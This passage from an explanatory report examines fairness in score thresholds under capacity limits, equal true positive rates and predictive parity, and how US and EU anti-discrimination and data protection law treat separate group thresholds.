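where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates and Δ is the gap between the groups' true positive rates. The weights α, β and γ reflect how much the organisation cares about missed cases, wasted places and equality. If the resulting threshold would select more people than there are places, the method raises it until the number fits.

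They tested the method with three types of model on census income data (comparing groups by sex), COMPAS (by race) and a diabetes dataset (by age). There were places for 25% of people. In 80.8% of the 9,000 cases, capacity determined the threshold, so the weights made no difference and the method selected the quarter of people with the highest scores. In their main comparison, the gaps in true positive rates between groups were 25 percentage points for income, 32 for COMPAS and 1 for diabetes.

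The 80.8% figure depends heavily on the weights. With α at 0.5, capacity determined the threshold in 32% of cases, and with α at 3 or more it always did. In the main comparison, the threshold chosen without considering capacity selected 99% of people, which makes the gap disappear because almost nobody is left out.

When capacity didn't determine the threshold, the chosen threshold was stricter than capacity required and left places empty. On COMPAS, raising γ from 0.5 to 3 narrowed the average gap from 19.5 to 16.4 points, but the overall true positive rate fell from 32.5% to 26.2%. In the unequal-risk example, the threshold at 25% capacity is 0.63 and the gap in true positive rates is 0.29. Raising the threshold to 0.8 narrows the gap to 0.26 but leaves more than half of the places unused.

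Singh and colleagues also report that demographic parity rules find only 18% of the people with the outcome in the income data, 8% in COMPAS and under 1% in the diabetes data. But these rules selected only 17%, 8% and 1% of people, although there were places for 25%. Singh and colleagues don't explain how they built the rules. In the unequal-risk example, with places for 25% of people, separate thresholds with equal selection rates find 46% of the people with the outcome, compared with 48% for a shared threshold.

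When Singh and colleagues raised capacity from 10% to 40%, the average gap in true positive rates fell from 14 to 11 percentage points, and the share of cases found rose from 26% to 68%.

A shared threshold doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because an organisation can ignore information about one group, as the bank does when it scores applicants only on their ZIP code. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example that benefits the group whose information is ignored. A fifth of Black defendants and a fifth of white defendants reoffend, and an official detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. The official uses prior arrests to identify Black defendants with a 40% risk, but ignores arrests for white defendants and gives them all a risk of 20%. The official therefore detains only Black defendants.

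### Equal precision

Some people want a decision to mean the same thing in each group, so that the outcome is equally common across groups among those selected, and also among those turned down. Benger and Ligett call this predictive parity. Calibrated scores don't guarantee it. In the unequal-risk example, with a shared threshold of 0.5, 75% of those selected in A have the outcome, compared with 67% in B.

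Separate thresholds are usually not enough to equalise both precision and the share of rejected people who have the outcome. Raising B's threshold to 0.625 increases its precision to 75%, but 26.5% of the people turned down in B then have the outcome, compared with 25% in A. To match both figures, the organisation has to make its decisions about A slightly worse. It can apply a threshold of 0.516 to a randomly chosen 97% of A and give each person in the other 3% a 48% chance of a place by lottery.

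The result satisfies predictive parity, but it selects 48% of A and 14% of B. The selection gap has grown from 25 percentage points to 34.

Benger and Ligett find the combinations of the two figures that both groups can reach and pick the most accurate. They applied this method to credit scores for white and Black Americans. The most accurate rule without predictive parity was right 88.2% of the time. Among the applicants it approved, 91% of white and 79% of Black applicants would repay; among those it refused, 20% and 13% would. With predictive parity, the figures for both groups were 91% among approved applicants and 23% among refused applicants, so a larger share of those refused in each group would have repaid. Accuracy fell to 86.8%, and the rule for white applicants needed a lottery.

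On census income data, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7%. The scores were only approximately calibrated, but the remaining differences between women and men averaged less than half a percentage point. With many groups, there may be no combination that all of them can reach.

### Keeping group thresholds up to date

An organisation can use a separate threshold for each group only if it knows each person's group when it decides. Many organisations don't have this information, as the missing records in New York's hiring audits show, and some people decline to give it.

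Group thresholds also have to be reset when the budget changes. In the unequal-risk example, doubling the places from 10% to 20% means that equal selection rates require thresholds of 0.80 and 0.55 instead of 0.90 and 0.68. If the organisation lowered both by 0.10, it would select 20% of A and 17% of B. It can avoid this by storing each group's ranking instead of a pair of thresholds, then selecting the same percentage from the top of each. Rodolfa and colleagues' merged list can similarly be used to equalise true positive rates when the budget changes, but it needs outcomes from an earlier period, which go out of date as the population changes.

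### American law

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 largely rules out separate thresholds in employment by barring employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Singh and colleagues cite this provision to support using a shared threshold, and argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act imposes similar limits on lenders. Public bodies that set thresholds by race must also pass the strictest constitutional test, which few policies do. Three of the four settings in Rodolfa and colleagues' study avoid most of these problems because they define groups by income, school poverty or age for grade.

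The 1991 Act also wrote liability for disparate impact into Title VII. An employer can be liable for the gap that a shared threshold produces, but may not close it by setting different cutoffs for different groups. It can look for a better test or a different shared threshold, preferably before it sees the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because too few minority candidates did well. The Court said employers may still consider how to make a test fair to everyone while they are designing it.

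Federal agencies largely abandoned disparate impact rules in 2026. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding the disparate impact part of its civil rights rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department did the same in July, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that it now treats a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement in August, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

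The effect of these changes depends on who else can sue. Job applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, even after the EEOC's vote to rescind the four-fifths rule. Title VI bars race discrimination in federally funded programs, but private plaintiffs have been unable to enforce its disparate impact rules since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so when an agency drops its rule, nobody can enforce it.

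In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) eliminated or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes a lawsuit that two organisations filed against the changes on 29 October. (Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.)

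Agencies have also withdrawn support for programs that openly favor disadvantaged groups. The closest lawful equivalent of a group-specific threshold in American lending is the special purpose credit program, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. The CFPB withdrew its 2020 advice on setting up such programs, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. In August 2026, seven federal agencies rescinded 2022 guidance that had encouraged these programs, as Volkova reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026). The EEOC rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, which it now considers inconsistent with Title VII, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*.

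An American organisation therefore faces less federal pressure to close a gap between groups than it did a few years ago, but using a separate threshold for each group is still legally risky.

### European Union law

EU law also restricts separate thresholds, but it puts more pressure on organisations to justify a shared one. Under the EU's equality directives, a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. This applies to employment and, for sex and ethnic origin, to many goods and services. The directives set no numerical benchmark like the four-fifths rule, so courts judge each case on its facts. An employer whose threshold produces a large gap may have to show why the threshold needs to be that high.

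Setting a different threshold for women or for an ethnic group is normally direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify than indirect discrimination. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge women and men different premiums based on their risks. EU equality directives do allow "positive action" to make up for disadvantages, but in hiring the Court has accepted a preference for women only between similarly qualified candidates, and only if the employer also considers each candidate individually. A fixed lower threshold for one sex would be hard to reconcile with those rulings.

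Data protection law is another obstacle. Unless an exception applies, it generally prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnic origin or health, though not sex. One exception, in the EU's AI Act of 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, under safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This exception can help a provider measure a gap between groups, but it doesn't override the ban on direct discrimination.
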